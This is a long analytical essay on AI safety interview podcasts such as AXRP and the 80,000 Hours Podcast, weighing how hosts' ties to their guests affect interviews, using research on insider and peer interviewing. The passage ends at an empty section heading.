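# Community-run AI safety podcasts and the problem of the insider interviewer

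## The shows, their hosts and why an insider's questions are a problem

Several long-running interview podcasts about AI safety come from inside the field they cover, including the 80,000 Hours Podcast, AXRP, the Future of Life Institute Podcast and The Inside View. Most of their hosts know the work first-hand. The hosts interview researchers, policy advisers and activists, usually for an hour or two and occasionally for more than three. An *insider interviewer* is a host who belongs to the same professional or social community as the guest. Anyone studying what people in AI safety believed in a given year, and why they acted as they did, will eventually want to quote these interviews, and will have to decide how far to trust what one colleague told another.

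The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, organisations and forums that work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, and its members largely know one another. Many of its early members and much of its early money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The two groups only partly overlap, since many effective altruists work on other problems, such as malaria or factory farming, and an engineer can spend a career on AI safety without joining the movement. Existential catastrophe is a recurring worry on all four shows, and AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, defines it as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential".

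### Four shows from one field

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good. Its podcast has the same purpose, and guests go through the case for and against working on a given problem. The first episode came out in June 2017, according to *80,000 Hours Podcast*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Rob Wiblin, an economist who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, hosted most episodes for the first eight years. Luisa Rodriguez, who had done cost-effectiveness research for charities, became the second host. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who had spent a year studying when human-level AI might arrive, is the third.

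The show used to range over pandemics, nuclear war, global poverty and animal welfare. AI now dominates it, though it still covers subjects as distant as a ceasefire in Ukraine. In *Changes to the 80k podcast*, an update the team posted after eight years of the show, one member said it had about 127,000 subscribers and expected around 80% of episodes to deal with AI. The team hopes to reach people who have to make decisions about AI without a technical background, and the episodes are suitable for them. One on AI and nuclear weapons, for example, starts by explaining how deterrence works. Episodes vary widely in length. Wiblin's solo commentary on an AI company's safety documents in April 2026 took about twenty minutes, while Rodriguez's conversation with Robert Long, who studies whether AI systems might be conscious, ran over three hours and twenty minutes. 80,000 Hours publishes full transcripts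 and usually gives the recording date. The show is still active, and its archive had 277 episodes by July 2026.

AXRP (pronounced axe-urp, short for the AI X-risk Research Podcast) is much more technical. Filan launched it in December 2020, when he was a doctoral candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. His first three guests, Andrew Critch, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, came from the same group, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). A typical episode works through one paper or line of research. The median length is 1 hour 47 minutes, according to Play Podcasts' directory entry, *AXRP*. In a February 2026 episode of *AXRP*, Filan spent two and a half hours with the researcher Caspar Oesterheld on program equilibrium, a branch of game theory in which the players are computer programs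 that can read each other's source code. A listener without some mathematics will get lost. Filan puts transcripts on the show's website, which makes AXRP the easiest of the four to quote exactly. New episodes have become rare, but the show continues. The fiftieth numbered episode appeared in August 2026, after a gap of more than five months.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which produces the Future of Life Institute Podcast, has a political programme. It makes grants, runs educational projects and argues for AI regulation before the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. The podcast has changed hosts more than once. Play Podcasts' *Future of Life Institute Podcast* dates the feed to 2015. Ariel Conn, an FLI staff member, hosted a monthly episode from July 2016 on AI, autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change, as Kumar wrote in *FLI June,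 2018 Newsletter* (2018). Her colleague Lucas Perry began a second series in April 2018 on the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want. That series ended in 2020 after 29 episodes. Perry was still publishing interviews in February 2022, according to Future of Life Institute's *Our content*. The present host and director is Gus Docker, who studied philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen.

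Episodes under Docker are shorter and less technical than AXRP's. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) promises one each week, but Play Podcasts calculates a rate closer to one every two weeks over the show's whole life, with a median length of 1 hour 5 minutes. Guests in autumn 2026 included FLI co-founder Meia Chita-Tegmark, who discussed what chatbots do to human psychology, and a filmmaker who had made a short film about the AI race. Conn's early episodes came with transcripts. For its spring 2026 episodes, FLI posted video, audio, brief notes and chapter times but no transcripts, so readers who want the exact words have to go back to the recordings.

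Michaël Trazzi covered the same subject with fewer resources in *The Inside View*. Trazzi explains that the name comes from forecasting, where an inside view is a prediction based on the details of the problem at hand, and an outside view is one based on how similar cases turned out. He has published about 52 episodes. Those from 2024 run from 33 minutes to 2 hours 16 minutes, and a few have transcripts. They include close readings of a single paper and arguments about politics. The newest episode in the feed is an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans from 23 August 2024, so the show is either dormant or finished.

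### What the recordings preserve

Much of the reasoning in this field was never written up as a paper but was explained at length in podcast interviews. Holly Elmore, who organised protests for a pause in AI development, spent an hour and forty minutes with Trazzi in January 2024 explaining what she thought protests could achieve and what might lead the head of an AI company to stop. Activists and funders have little reason to set out such thinking in a journal. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who went on to direct large philanthropic grants, has appeared on the 80,000 Hours Podcast five times. In an early episode he talked about philanthropy that takes big risks, and by the fourth he was discussing how AI systems might take over. A historian can trace how his attention shifted more closely through these interviews than through anything he published academically.

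Readers can seldom learn from a paper who had the idea, what worried its authors before they released it, or what they think of it a year later. When Eli Lifland came on AXRP to discuss *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superhuman AI could arrive within a few years, Filan asked him who had done what, why the scenario has two endings, how people had received it and what he now thought about the speed of the transition. Trazzi asked Evans where his ideas come from and whether alignment researchers should aim to publish at all.

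The shows have also helped build the field they cover. *Changes to the 80k podcast* cites a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, on what had drawn people to work on global catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours was a leading influence, and 45% of the respondents it had significantly influenced named the podcast as an important part of that. The podcast's team chose this figure while arguing for expanding the show, and it covers only people 80,000 Hours had influenced, not the whole field. Still, it is decent evidence that a fair number of people now working on these risks first heard the arguments in Wiblin's interviews. By 2023, some listeners may have taken for granted claims that a host had left unchallenged in 2018.

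A recording needs the same care as any dated document. In January 2024, Trazzi released a conversation with the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish that they had recorded a year earlier, with some parts cut. Wiblin interviewed the biosecurity expert Richard Moulange in January 2026, and Moulange went on secondment to the British government before the interview was released. Speakers also make mistakes. Oesterheld later decided that one of his answers to Filan, two hours into the episode on program equilibrium, was wrong. Filan printed the correction in the episode notes, where a reader who goes straight to a search result in the transcript could easily miss it.

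### Better questions, and questions that nobody asks

An insider host who shares the guest's knowledge can ask better questions, but may not ask the necessary ones if they also share the guest's beliefs and loyalties. Both can happen in the same interview.

Filan's January 2026 episode with David Rein shows both the value of an insider interviewer and the problem with one. Rein works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and he helped write the paper behind its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Filan asked him why a task's length should stand for its difficulty, whether the apparent progress comes from spending more money on running the models, and how closely METR's test tasks resemble real work. They also discussed a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord that interprets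 the data differently, and a reply to it. Few general reporters would have got that far, and it would be hard to find a better explanation of the measure. But METR now employs Filan too, on risk assessment, according to his METR staff profile, *Daniel Filan*. Whether he already had the job at the time of the interview affects how one reads the ten minutes they spent on why METR measures capabilities at all. He may well have pressed the point, but a reader has to check, which would be unnecessary if the interviewer had no ties to METR.

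Averaging the two claims into a single grade for a show's reliability would be a mistake. The knowledge a host shares with a guest mostly affects questions about method, while shared loyalty mostly affects questions about conduct, money and whether a project should exist. An episode can be excellent on the first group of questions and worthless on the second. Readers are likely to trust a show too much because they can see the host's expertise throughout a transcript, in precise terms and well-chosen counterexamples, but can't see the questions the host never thought of or decided not to ask.

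Outsiders do not always make better interviewers. A host who cannot follow a technical answer cannot tell when the guest has dodged the question, and guests can easily dismiss a hostile question from someone who has misunderstood their work. Much also depends on the purpose of the interview. In a *collaborative interview*, the host tries to help guests give the best account of their own views; in an *adversarial interview*, the host tries to test or expose weaknesses in what the guest says or has done. AXRP is mostly collaborative. Filan says he hopes to learn why a piece of research exists and how it might reduce the risk from AI. This approach works well for learning what someone believes, but poorly for testing whether the belief withstands criticism. Many podcast episodes mix the two approaches. Midway through his interview with Moulange, for example, Wiblin argued that defence against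 AI-assisted bioweapons was hopeless and left Moulange to persuade him otherwise.

### Three faults that come apart

Soft questioning, shared assumptions and a narrow choice of guests are separate problems, though critics of insider interviews tend to treat them as one. A show can have any one of them without the others, and the evidence for each comes from a different source.

A *softball question* is one that the guest can answer comfortably, without having to defend a claim or an action. Friendship makes softballs more likely but not inevitable. In February 2024 Trazzi recorded a conversation with Emil Wallner, the founder of an AI start-up, with whom he had been chatting daily about OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Trazzi was close to Wallner but disagreed with him about nearly everything that mattered. Wallner favoured open-source AI and faster development, and Trazzi, by his own account,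 "proceeded to confront him about AI risk". They argued over regulation, races between companies and whether worries about the distant future are scientific at all, and near the end Wallner went over what he had changed his mind about. A polite host can also ask softball questions of a complete stranger.

A *shared assumption* is a premise that host and guest both hold and that therefore goes unstated or unquestioned, even in a tough interview. Trazzi spent nearly ten minutes on an uncomfortable question for a safety researcher, whether Evans's own research might speed up the development of dangerous AI. But that question matters only if both people already accept that faster progress is bad. Someone who doubted that would have begun with a different question. Hosts and guests do sometimes discuss their shared premises. Early in their three-hour interview, Wiblin and Moulange spent about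 four minutes on whether people overstate the danger from bioterrorists, and later they spent another fifteen on people who dismiss the biological risks from AI. The show's chapter title for the later discussion calls that dismissal "a huge mistake". A listener with doubts hears them addressed only by people who don't share them.

A show's *guest pool* is the set of people it invites, described by employer, funder, field and opinion. A single interview can't reveal that the pool is narrow, because each episode might be rigorous even if the series is lopsided. A guest's affiliation also doesn't always predict their opinions. One commenter on *Changes to the 80k podcast* singled out an episode with Toby Ord for praise because Ord, "as central to EA as it gets", had cast doubt on trends in AI progress that many effective altruists take for granted.

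The four shows also share guests. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, have each been on AXRP, The Inside View and the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Filan (2025) interviewed Anthony Aguirre, one of the leaders of FLI, about FLI's work at a workshop run by FAR.AI, a research organisation whose founder, Adam Gleave, was one of AXRP's first guests. A reader who finds the same opinion on several of these shows may have found people who reached it independently, or a single circle of acquaintances who discuss it with each other.

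## What research has found when interviewers question their colleagues

The debate over whether a group's own members can study it fairly is much older than podcasting. The American sociologist Robert Merton took it up in *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), at a time of deepening social conflict when many groups claimed to have knowledge that outsiders could not reach. He concentrated on calls for a "black social science" and treated them as the model for similar claims based on sex, age, religion or nationality.

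Merton described two opposed positions. According to the Insider doctrine, outsiders can't understand a group because they neither grew up in it nor shared its members' experiences. An AI safety researcher who believes that no newspaper reporter could ever get the field right holds this view. According to the Outsider doctrine, members are too steeped in the group's customs to see it clearly, and only someone detached from it can. A critic who dismisses an interview only because the host and guest are friends is applying this doctrine. Mercer (2006), in *The challenges of insider research in educational institutions*, traces this faith in detachment to the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that a stranger could view a group's affairs with less prejudice.

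Merton thought both views were wrong because everyone belongs to several groups at once. The same person may be a woman, a Catholic, a chemist and a trade unionist, and different memberships matter in different situations. A rule that sorts people by only one of them will therefore give unstable answers. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Richard Moulange, he was an insider on the risks from AI but closer to a well-read outsider on the biology. Merton ended his paper with how insiders and outsiders can help each other by exchanging and combining what they know.

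Mercer goes further and treats insider status as a matter of degree. She draws on a four-year study of how two higher education institutions in the Middle East appraised their lecturers, including her. The degree to which she was an insider kept changing, even within a conversation. At the first institution, she sometimes sensed a change in rapport when she admitted that her latest student evaluation score had been one of the worst. At the second, redundancies during the research seemed to strengthen solidarity among the teachers and drew her closer to the people she was studying.

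Researchers have since tried to find out how much an interviewer's position changes the answers, mostly by reflecting on small sets of interviews they conducted themselves.

### An easy conversation that felt like an exam

One of the few studies that asked interviewees about being questioned by a colleague comes from British primary care. For *Interviewing one's peers* (Coar and Sim, 2006), Luan Coar, a general practitioner (GP), interviewed 15 practitioners in north-west England with a median of 24 years' experience: nine GPs, three consultant rheumatologists and three physical therapists. She asked how they understood osteoarthritis and explained it to patients. In the last five or ten minutes, she asked what it had been like to be interviewed by a fellow professional.

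Some of the answers support insider interviewing. One GP found the interviewer, a fellow doctor, easier to talk to than a non-professional because she understood more of what the GP was saying. Another complained to her about waiting lists as one doctor to another, and left it to politicians to fix them. All 15 interviewees were positive about the interview as a whole.

Coar had asked the GPs how they thought about a disease, but many of them took this as a test of their knowledge. She had told them at the start that there were no right or wrong answers. "But you'll fail me if I get the wrong answers," one GP replied. Another compared the interview to a viva, an oral examination, and worried about having forgotten a whole branch of treatments. Five of the nine GPs asked for feedback on their performance. One asked, half joking, where the information was going, which Coar and Sim took as a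 reference to official checks on doctors' competence.

The unease depended partly on how closely the interviewer's expertise matched the interviewee's. None of the consultants or therapists treated Coar, a GP, as a source of instruction. One therapist said that another physiotherapist would have been more worrying, because they might be thinking "he's talking rubbish". But the other two therapists each sought reassurance that they were answering all right. Coar's sense of her own role also shifted. Within a single interview she felt like a student hearing a cautionary tale and then like an expert whom the interviewee was consulting. Another GP seemed to forget that she was a doctor.

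Coar and Sim suspect that a social scientist would have caused less anxiety, because interviewees would not have expected one to know the right answers. This is plausible, but no social scientist conducted any of the interviews for comparison. Coar also both conducted the interviews and asked people whether they had minded being interviewed by a colleague. Coar and Sim acknowledge that asking this so directly may have encouraged polite replies, which makes the complaints more informative than the positive replies.

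Sharing an interviewer's circumstances can make people more frank or less. Several of Mercer's colleagues told her things in strict confidence, and one thought she would be "removed from the college immediately" if management heard them. But people may also fear a colleague's judgement, or soften the truth for someone they will go on working with. Some might sooner confide in an outsider who has no part in the institution's politics. Mercer had no way of knowing how much her colleagues kept back.

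Mercer's opinions were a further problem. She had talked freely about appraisal for 18 months before she began interviewing at the first institution, so most of her interviewees already knew her views. She is certain that this affected what they chose to tell her, though she can't say how. At the second institution she kept her views to herself until she had written up the research, and if anyone asked, she said only that she was studying an aspect of education management. The host of a long-running podcast is in much the same position as Mercer was at the first institution, except that the host's opinions are also available online.

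Interviewers who are strangers also get distorted answers. Mercer gives the example of the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who reported on the love lives of Samoan girls in the 1920s. Decades later, Derek Freeman argued that the girls were embarrassed by the questions of a liberated young American and made up stories. If he was right, Mead was easier to fool because she was an outsider.

In a more recent set of interviews, how well the interviewer knew someone was a poor guide to how frank that person would be. *Elite Interviewing as an In-Betweener* (Menzies, 2025) describes 22 interviews with people who had made education policy in England, including former ministers, civil servants and advisers. Menzies used to lead a think tank and still takes part in policy work, but he has never held an official post in Westminster. He calls himself an "in-betweener" because he had known some of these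 people for over a decade and others not at all.

Many of them talked comfortably about past mistakes. After her time was up, one asked Menzies whether anything she had said surprised him, and as they compared memories he came to see why she had had such unusual control over policy. Two people from an earlier period, whom he knew less well, stayed in what he calls "broadcast" mode and explained how policy works in general. This is what the Insider doctrine would predict. But a former colleague of those two, who on paper was no closer to Menzies, was humble and undefensive. An employer's rules, and how nervously a person interprets them, can also matter more than a long acquaintance. The interviewee Menzies knew best was noticeably reticent, and explained afterwards that the civil service code had restricted him. Another official, less close to Menzies but subject to the same code, had not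 felt constrained. Someone else Menzies had known for many years declined to be interviewed for fear of breaking the Official Secrets Act.

### Questions too obvious to ask

An interviewer who knows the setting understands references that would puzzle a stranger and can tell which lines of questioning are likely to be productive. The same familiarity can leave gaps for people who later read the transcript. Mercer collects earlier writers' observations that insiders sometimes don't ask the obvious question, avoid sensitive topics, and let interviewees pass over shared experiences without describing them. Insiders may also assume that their own view is far more common than it is.

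The sociologist Jennifer Platt, whom Mercer quotes, warned in 1981 that people interviewing their peers may be tempted to seem quick by grasping a point before the other person has stated it. They may also be tempted to treat the interview as an ordinary chat between colleagues and contribute gossip and embarrassing stories of their own. Explaining the project is awkward too, because a peer deserves a proper account of the study's purpose, but giving one invites discussion of the study and may influence the answers that follow.

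Other researchers have defended the behaviour that Platt warned against. Ann Oakley argued in 1981 that interviewers should not hold back their views or resist friendship, because sharing experiences builds trust. Mercer tried this approach at her first institution. When a lecturer described an appraiser who had sat through student presentations without observing any teaching, Mercer replied that exactly the same thing had happened to her.

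On another occasion Mercer went further. When a lecturer said that management didn't know how to use its well-qualified staff, she suggested that the lecturer might feel "slightly insulted" by the appraisal system. "Definitely insulted, from the very beginning," the lecturer answered. Anyone who quoted only that reply as evidence of how teachers felt would be quoting a word that Mercer had chosen. An academic from another institution who read two of the transcripts clearly thought that she had led people into saying things they had not meant to say.

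After that Mercer talked less. When she waited and smiled, people mostly finished their sentences with the same phrases she had wanted to supply. This suggests that her earlier prompts had often anticipated what people would say rather than steered them, but you can't tell which from a transcript in which the interviewer speaks first. Mercer remains undecided about how far an interviewer can push someone into saying what they don't mean. She now favours restraint mainly because it removes the suspicion of steering.

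Coar and Sim faced the same difficulty in interpreting their interviews. A doctor reading doctors' answers may fit them into the framework all doctors learn and miss whatever lies outside it. They suggest having a clinician and a non-clinician interpret such material together, which is close to the exchange Merton had in mind.

### Knowing enough to object

Familiarity also allows an interviewer to object when an answer is wrong. Menzies describes discussing a policy blunder with a former special adviser (a political appointee who often handles the media). The adviser began by blaming two individuals. When Menzies asked why the government had not taken a different course, the adviser defended his actions without answering. Menzies then described what he remembered of the circumstances. The adviser conceded that "we" had announced the policy disastrously, but corrected himself mid-sentence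 to blame a minister, and then blamed the prime minister's office. Menzies pressed him again, recalling a meeting at which two ministers had seemed almost jubilant about the cuts they could make. The adviser moved on to the opposition and to a possible conspiracy by insiders.

A host without those memories would probably have had to accept the opening version. Even with them, Menzies doesn't claim to have extracted the true story. He recorded how a practised spinner of news presents a failure when someone who was nearby keeps objecting. The two men had never met before the interview, although they had moved in the same circles for years, and Menzies had spent much of that time criticising the policies in question. It is hard to say whether his inside knowledge or his opposition to those policies did more to make him persistent.

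An outsider can gain some of this knowledge through preparation. *Challenges and Best-practice Recommendations for Designing and Conducting Interviews with Elite Informants* (Solarino and Aguinis, 2020) reviewed research on interviewing people at the top of organisations and found that they often begin by testing the interviewer. In one case, a law firm partner pointed out that a researcher had written "Part IIA" instead of "Part 2A" in the name of a statute. The slip was trivial, but it left the researcher deferential and changed the rest of the data collection. Other interviewers have obtained extra information simply because they seemed to know more than they did.

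Menzies was a persistent interviewer, but he lists several ways in which closeness to his interviewees might have led him to go easy on them without noticing. Someone on the edge of an elite may be especially anxious to seem on its side. A researcher who still works in the field has a career to protect, and one who took part in the events may, like the interviewee, want those events remembered kindly. Interviewees' trust also gave him duties that no consent form listed: he often checked quotations with people before using them, even when the quotations would be anonymous, because they expected him to handle their words with care.

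An obvious weakness of his account as evidence is that he is judging his own work. He wrote structured notes within a day or two of 20 of the interviews and coded about 70 passages from the transcripts, so he was not relying on memory alone. But no interviewer without his connections asked the same people the same questions.

### Interviewing one's own kind of people

The choice of whom to interview matters as well as the questions. Solarino and Aguinis drew on 46 publications and on replies from 37 researchers who had published elite interviews in leading management journals, out of 62 they contacted. By far the most common complaint, which 78% mentioned, was that busy and powerful people were hard to reach. Researchers reached them through alumni networks, friends and earlier interviewees, and one had gone to college with a chief executive's son.

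People reached in this way tend to be, in the words of an older handbook, "one's own kind of people". They often think as the researcher does, so neither side challenges what both believe. The problem grows when each interviewee recommends the next, a method called snowball sampling. Of the researchers, 76% had relied on snowball or convenience samples when they couldn't get a sample designed to suit the question. Researchers usually stop when interviews no longer add anything new, which happens early among like-minded people. The resulting agreement looks like a finding even if it mostly reflects who knew whom.

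Solarino and Aguinis recommend starting with people outside one's own network, particularly those most able to upset one's assumptions. They also advise looking for disconfirming cases, meaning people whose circumstances or opinions would undermine the conclusion if it were wrong, even after the answers have begun to repeat. The advice is sensible and comes from experienced people, but the experts were all published authors, and their replies don't show how often the recommended order changes a result. Still, the advice seems needed, since 16% of the 37 experts named interviewee bias as a challenge and only one (3%) named researcher bias.

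### Neighbours and strangers at the door

Survey researchers have come closer to measuring the effect of familiarity. They normally send interviewers who have never met the respondent, on the theory that people will tell a stranger things they would hide from a neighbour. The practice is old, but for a long time hardly anyone tested it. *The relationship between interviewer-respondent familiarity and family planning outcomes*, a study from the Democratic Republic of Congo, notes that research on interviewers has mostly dealt with traits such as age, gender and race.

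Weinreb (2006), in *The Limitations of Stranger-Interviewers in Rural Kenya*, used a survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly over time. Insider interviewers got higher response rates than strangers, and their respondents gave more consistent answers from one round to the next. Data collected by female insiders seemed better on most questions and no worse on the others. Consistent answers can still be false, since a person can repeat the same falsehood for years, but the results count against the assumption that distance improves data.

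Weinreb and two colleagues then ran an experiment in a provincial town in the Dominican Republic in the summer of 2010. According to the World Bank's development blog, they gave six experienced interviewers from the capital and 24 recruits from the town the same training, then randomly assigned lists of respondents among them. Without random assignment, the friendlier households might have ended up with the local interviewers. *A test of the stranger-interviewer norm in the Dominican Republic* (Sana, Stecklov and Weinreb, 2016) divides the interviewers into outsiders, locals whom the respondent didn't know, and insiders who already knew the respondent. The researchers could check up to 18 of each person's answers, mostly against official documents the respondent had. Contrary to what the usual rule would predict, respondents were more reluctant to show those documents to outsiders.

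A post on the same World Bank blog reports that answers differed on some important questions but were statistically equivalent on a great many others. Birth control was one of the sensitive subjects. *Family Planning for Strangers* (Stecklov, Weinreb and Sana, 2015) started from the suspicion that Dominican surveys had overstated reliance on sterilisation, because reported levels were well above what regional patterns would suggest. Respondents in the experiment reported more sterilisation to outsiders than to interviewers they knew or who came from their own community. This fits the suspicion that using strangers as interviewers had inflated the figures, though the comparison alone can't prove which interviewers heard the truth.

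Only part of this carries over to a podcast. Survey interviewers read out fixed questions, mostly about plain facts, and the answers are pooled in a table. A podcast host writes the questions and can change them after each answer, so familiarity affects the questions as well as the answers. The guest speaks under their own name, usually with a paper, an organisation or a cause to promote, and potential employers and funders may be listening. There is also no official record against which to check a guest's account of why a laboratory delayed a publication or a funder turned down a project. The experiments do undermine the idea that strangers are neutral interviewers and that acquaintances can only do worse, but they can't show that a guest would answer a colleague honestly about such a decision.

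### What to expect from a podcast

This work suggests that friendship will probably do less to encourage candour on a podcast than in a private research interview. The researchers whom Solarino and Aguinis consulted relied above all on confidentiality and neutrality to get honest answers, and a podcast guest has no confidentiality and often knows what the host thinks. Guests will probably be frank mostly about things they can admit with little risk, such as a flaw in an old experiment, and less often about colleagues or money.

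A guest's job probably affects how openly they speak more than their friendship with the host does. One of the consulted researchers found it harder to get honest answers from current executives than from people who had retired or left the company, or from managers just below the top. This finding and the reticence of Menzies's friend suggest that someone who has left an AI company will usually say more about it to a stranger than a current employee will to an old friend.

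Guests on the most technical shows will probably sometimes react as the GPs did. When asked why they believe something, they may treat the question as a test of whether they know the literature, and leave out the hunch that persuaded them. This is probably most common when host and guest work on nearly the same problem, as they do on many episodes of AXRP. A less specialised host might hear the hunch but be unable to judge it.

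The host's published views should also influence the guest's answers. A rough test is to compare one guest's interviews across several of these shows. If the emphasis shifts towards each host's known opinion, the guest may be accommodating the host, although people also change their minds between recordings. The influence should be strongest where the host uses a loaded word before the guest does.

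Insiders can be tough interviewers. Menzies was toughest with a man from his own world whose policies he had spent years attacking. By the same logic, the hardest questions on these podcasts should come from hosts who know the guest's work closely and disagree with it, as Michaël Trazzi did with Emil Wallner. Any show that finds its guests through friends will rarely have such pairings.

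## Establishing the interviewer's ties to the guest

Before judging the questions in an interview, a reader should find out how the host and guest were connected on the day they recorded it. The reader should note who employed the host, who paid for the show, what the host was publicly trying to achieve and how the two knew each other, then compare these with the guest's own employer, funders and aims. The date matters because people in this field change jobs often and episodes can come out months after recording. A host who joined the guest's organisation after the interview was in a different position from one already on its payroll, but a later staff page would list both.

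### Where to look

The recording date is easiest to find on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Wiblin (2026) gives it as 15 May 2026 in the notes to a video about METR's stress tests, alongside the production credits. On AXRP, listeners have to get it from the conversation itself. When David Rein described what AI models could "currently" do, Filan interrupted to explain that this meant late September 2025, since he might take a while to edit the episode. The episode came out at the start of January 2026.

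The recording of Eli Lifland's episode, AXRP's *50* (2026), is harder to date. The written introduction mentions AI 2040, the latest project from Lifland's group, but in the conversation Lifland was still deciding what to call the group's next scenario. If that scenario is AI 2040, he and Filan recorded the episode before AI 2040 appeared. The August publication date gives only the latest possible date for the conversation.

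An interviewer's employer usually lists them on its staff page but removes them when they leave, so a dated copy from a web archive is better than the live page. The show's own site may not disclose the interviewer's ties. In *About*, Filan credits AXRP's editors, composer and transcriber but doesn't name his own employer or the show's funder.

He thanks the funders aloud at the end of each episode, so someone who arrives from a search result may never hear their names. The credits also change. In January 2026 he thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within effective altruism, and by August he was thanking Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Individual patrons contributed both times. A reader should therefore check the credits of the episode in question against the funder's published list of grants. American charities also file annual tax returns that anyone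 can read, but these usually leave out the donors' names.

Most shows state their aims on their front page, but a host's personal relations are much harder to trace. Joint papers, acknowledgements and past workplaces reveal some of them, and sometimes a host mentions one, as Trazzi did with Emil Wallner. While recommending a paper to Rein, Filan remarked that its author had been a colleague "back when I was at CHAI". The remark took a few seconds and was enough for listeners to understand why he knew the paper.

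### Filan's changing employers

AXRP is a good show to practise on because Filan has worked in several parts of the field while hosting it. In his first three episodes, while he was still a student at CHAI, he interviewed people from his own research group, some of whom might later help him find a job. A student starting a podcast will naturally begin with the people nearby. The tie gives little reason to doubt what those guests said about how their papers worked, but more reason to discount anything in those episodes about whether CHAI's approach was right.

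By autumn 2024 Filan was probably working for MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors. METR lists him as a former senior research manager there. The start and end dates of that job are not public, but his posts suggest when he held it. He published a notice about MATS applications on AXRP's site between the episodes of late August and late September 2024. On the forum LessWrong, where he posts as DanielFilan, he shared a MATS curriculum that October and an article on how MATS selects its mentors in January 2025. MATS needs mentors who are established safety researchers, much like AXRP's guests. Someone in Filan's position might therefore want a guest's goodwill for reasons unrelated to the podcast, and a reader of the episodes from those months has reason to check whether the guest was also a MATS mentor.

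Filan's job at METR is the hardest to place in time. On 3 February 2026, METR's site listed him as a member of its technical staff. By 13 June, it described him as "no longer affiliated". Neither version of the page gives a start date, and the later one gives no end date. The public record doesn't show whether Filan was already Rein's colleague when they recorded in late September 2025, was in talks about a job, or had no thought of working there.

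Filan's wording suggests that he was still an outsider to METR. In AXRP's *47* (2026), he asked Rein what he might "see out of METR" in the next year, referred to "you and your colleagues at METR", and wondered whether METR was the best organisation to track how people use AI. But an employee might well talk like this for the audience's sake. Either way, Filan had known people at METR for some time, having interviewed its founder, Beth Barnes, on two earlier episodes, the second in July 2024.

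The episode doesn't resolve the matter. Filan opens by telling listeners where Rein works and never mentions a job of his own there, present or future. Near the end, Rein says that METR is hiring, and Filan thanks him for coming. The written description dates from well after the recording, because it quotes a time horizon of nearly five hours for a newer model, while Rein gave about two and a quarter hours for the best model in the conversation. If Filan had accepted a job at METR by then, he could have mentioned it in the description.

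The episode's known funding sources differ from METR's. The Long-Term Future Fund and patrons supported the episode, while METR announced in October 2024 that it had received support through the Audacious Project, which channels large donations to charities. This comparison is incomplete because METR has other donors.

### What a missing disclosure would prove

If a contract turned up showing that METR already employed Filan in September 2025, it would prove that listeners lacked a fact they needed to weigh the interview. He still might not have hidden the job deliberately, since he usually seems to introduce only the guest. Readers would still have to judge whether he went easy on Rein from the questions and answers alone.

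The contract would still matter, because employees hear about internal disputes that they may not be free to raise in public. A host bound in this way might avoid a good question without feeling any loyalty. The civil service code had the same effect on the interviewee Menzies knew best. Rein's statements about METR's purpose or how it works would then need support from someone outside METR, but his account of a published measurement would need less because anyone can check it against the paper.

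Evidence that Filan joined METR only later would not fully rule out a conflict of interest either. A person who hopes for a job offer has more reason to be agreeable than one with a secure contract, and staff pages don't show who hopes to be hired. I would treat the months before a host joins an organisation much like the months after, at least for questions about whether that organisation's work is worth doing.

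Some undisclosed ties deserve less attention. AXRP's *48* (2026) came out twelve days after the date of METR's listing. In the introduction, Filan presented Guive Assadi as chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI labs, and again left out his own employer. But the episode was about Assadi's blog post on property rights for AI systems, a subject in which METR had no obvious stake.

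The Lifland episode is a less comfortable case, although it came out after Filan had left METR. They discuss growth in time horizons, METR's measure, and Lifland's group used such trends in its forecasts. If they recorded before June, Filan may have been discussing his employer's best-known product with someone who relied on it. He does not mention METR as an employer in his opening or closing remarks, and a reader who knew only the publication date would have no reason to ask whether he still worked there when they recorded.

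### A podcast that is meant to change careers

The ties at 80,000 Hours are easier to establish. Coefficient Giving funds the organisation, which uses the podcast to move people into careers it thinks are important. A host there has more reason to ask how a listener could enter the guest's field than to spend an hour on whether the field is wasting talented people's time, although some episodes discuss the case against working on a problem.

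The interviewer's ties to the guest matter most when the guest describes what the field needs. For example, a claim that AI safety is short of policy researchers is partly a job advertisement, and the host's organisation wants people to act on it. The claim may well be true, but a historian would find better evidence of a shortage in vacancy lists and hiring records than in several guests saying the same thing on the same show.

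Open Philanthropy, the funder, has tried to measure how well the recruiting works. In its 2023 survey, 66 of 329 respondents (20%) put 80,000 Hours among the four biggest influences on their careers. That figure covers the whole organisation, including its website and personal advice, so it doesn't isolate the podcast's effect. The podcast team quoted a figure of 45% from the same survey, which, if applied to those 66 people, would give about 30 people, or 9% of the sample. This is a rough guess, because the two figures may be based on different definitions of influence.

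Open Philanthropy warned that its sample was skewed, so the 20% figure can't be applied to the whole field. It also funded the organisation whose success it was measuring, although I see no sign that this distorted the count.

The guest can also be a funder of the show. Holden Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy during some of his appearances, so he was being interviewed by a host whose salary Open Philanthropy helped to pay. Those episodes are therefore a poor place to look for criticism of how he gave money away. People whom Open Philanthropy turned down or never funded are a better place to start.

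Podcasts other than 80,000 Hours also recruit people into the field. Near the end of his interview with Lifland, Filan said that many of his listeners were early in their careers in AI safety and asked what research they should take up. Lifland suggested that they write critiques of other people's work, including *AI 2027*, and pick out the number in his group's model that they thought most wrong. So when a guest welcomes criticism, a question meant to bring people into the field can also bring in critics.

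### Hosts and producers who campaign

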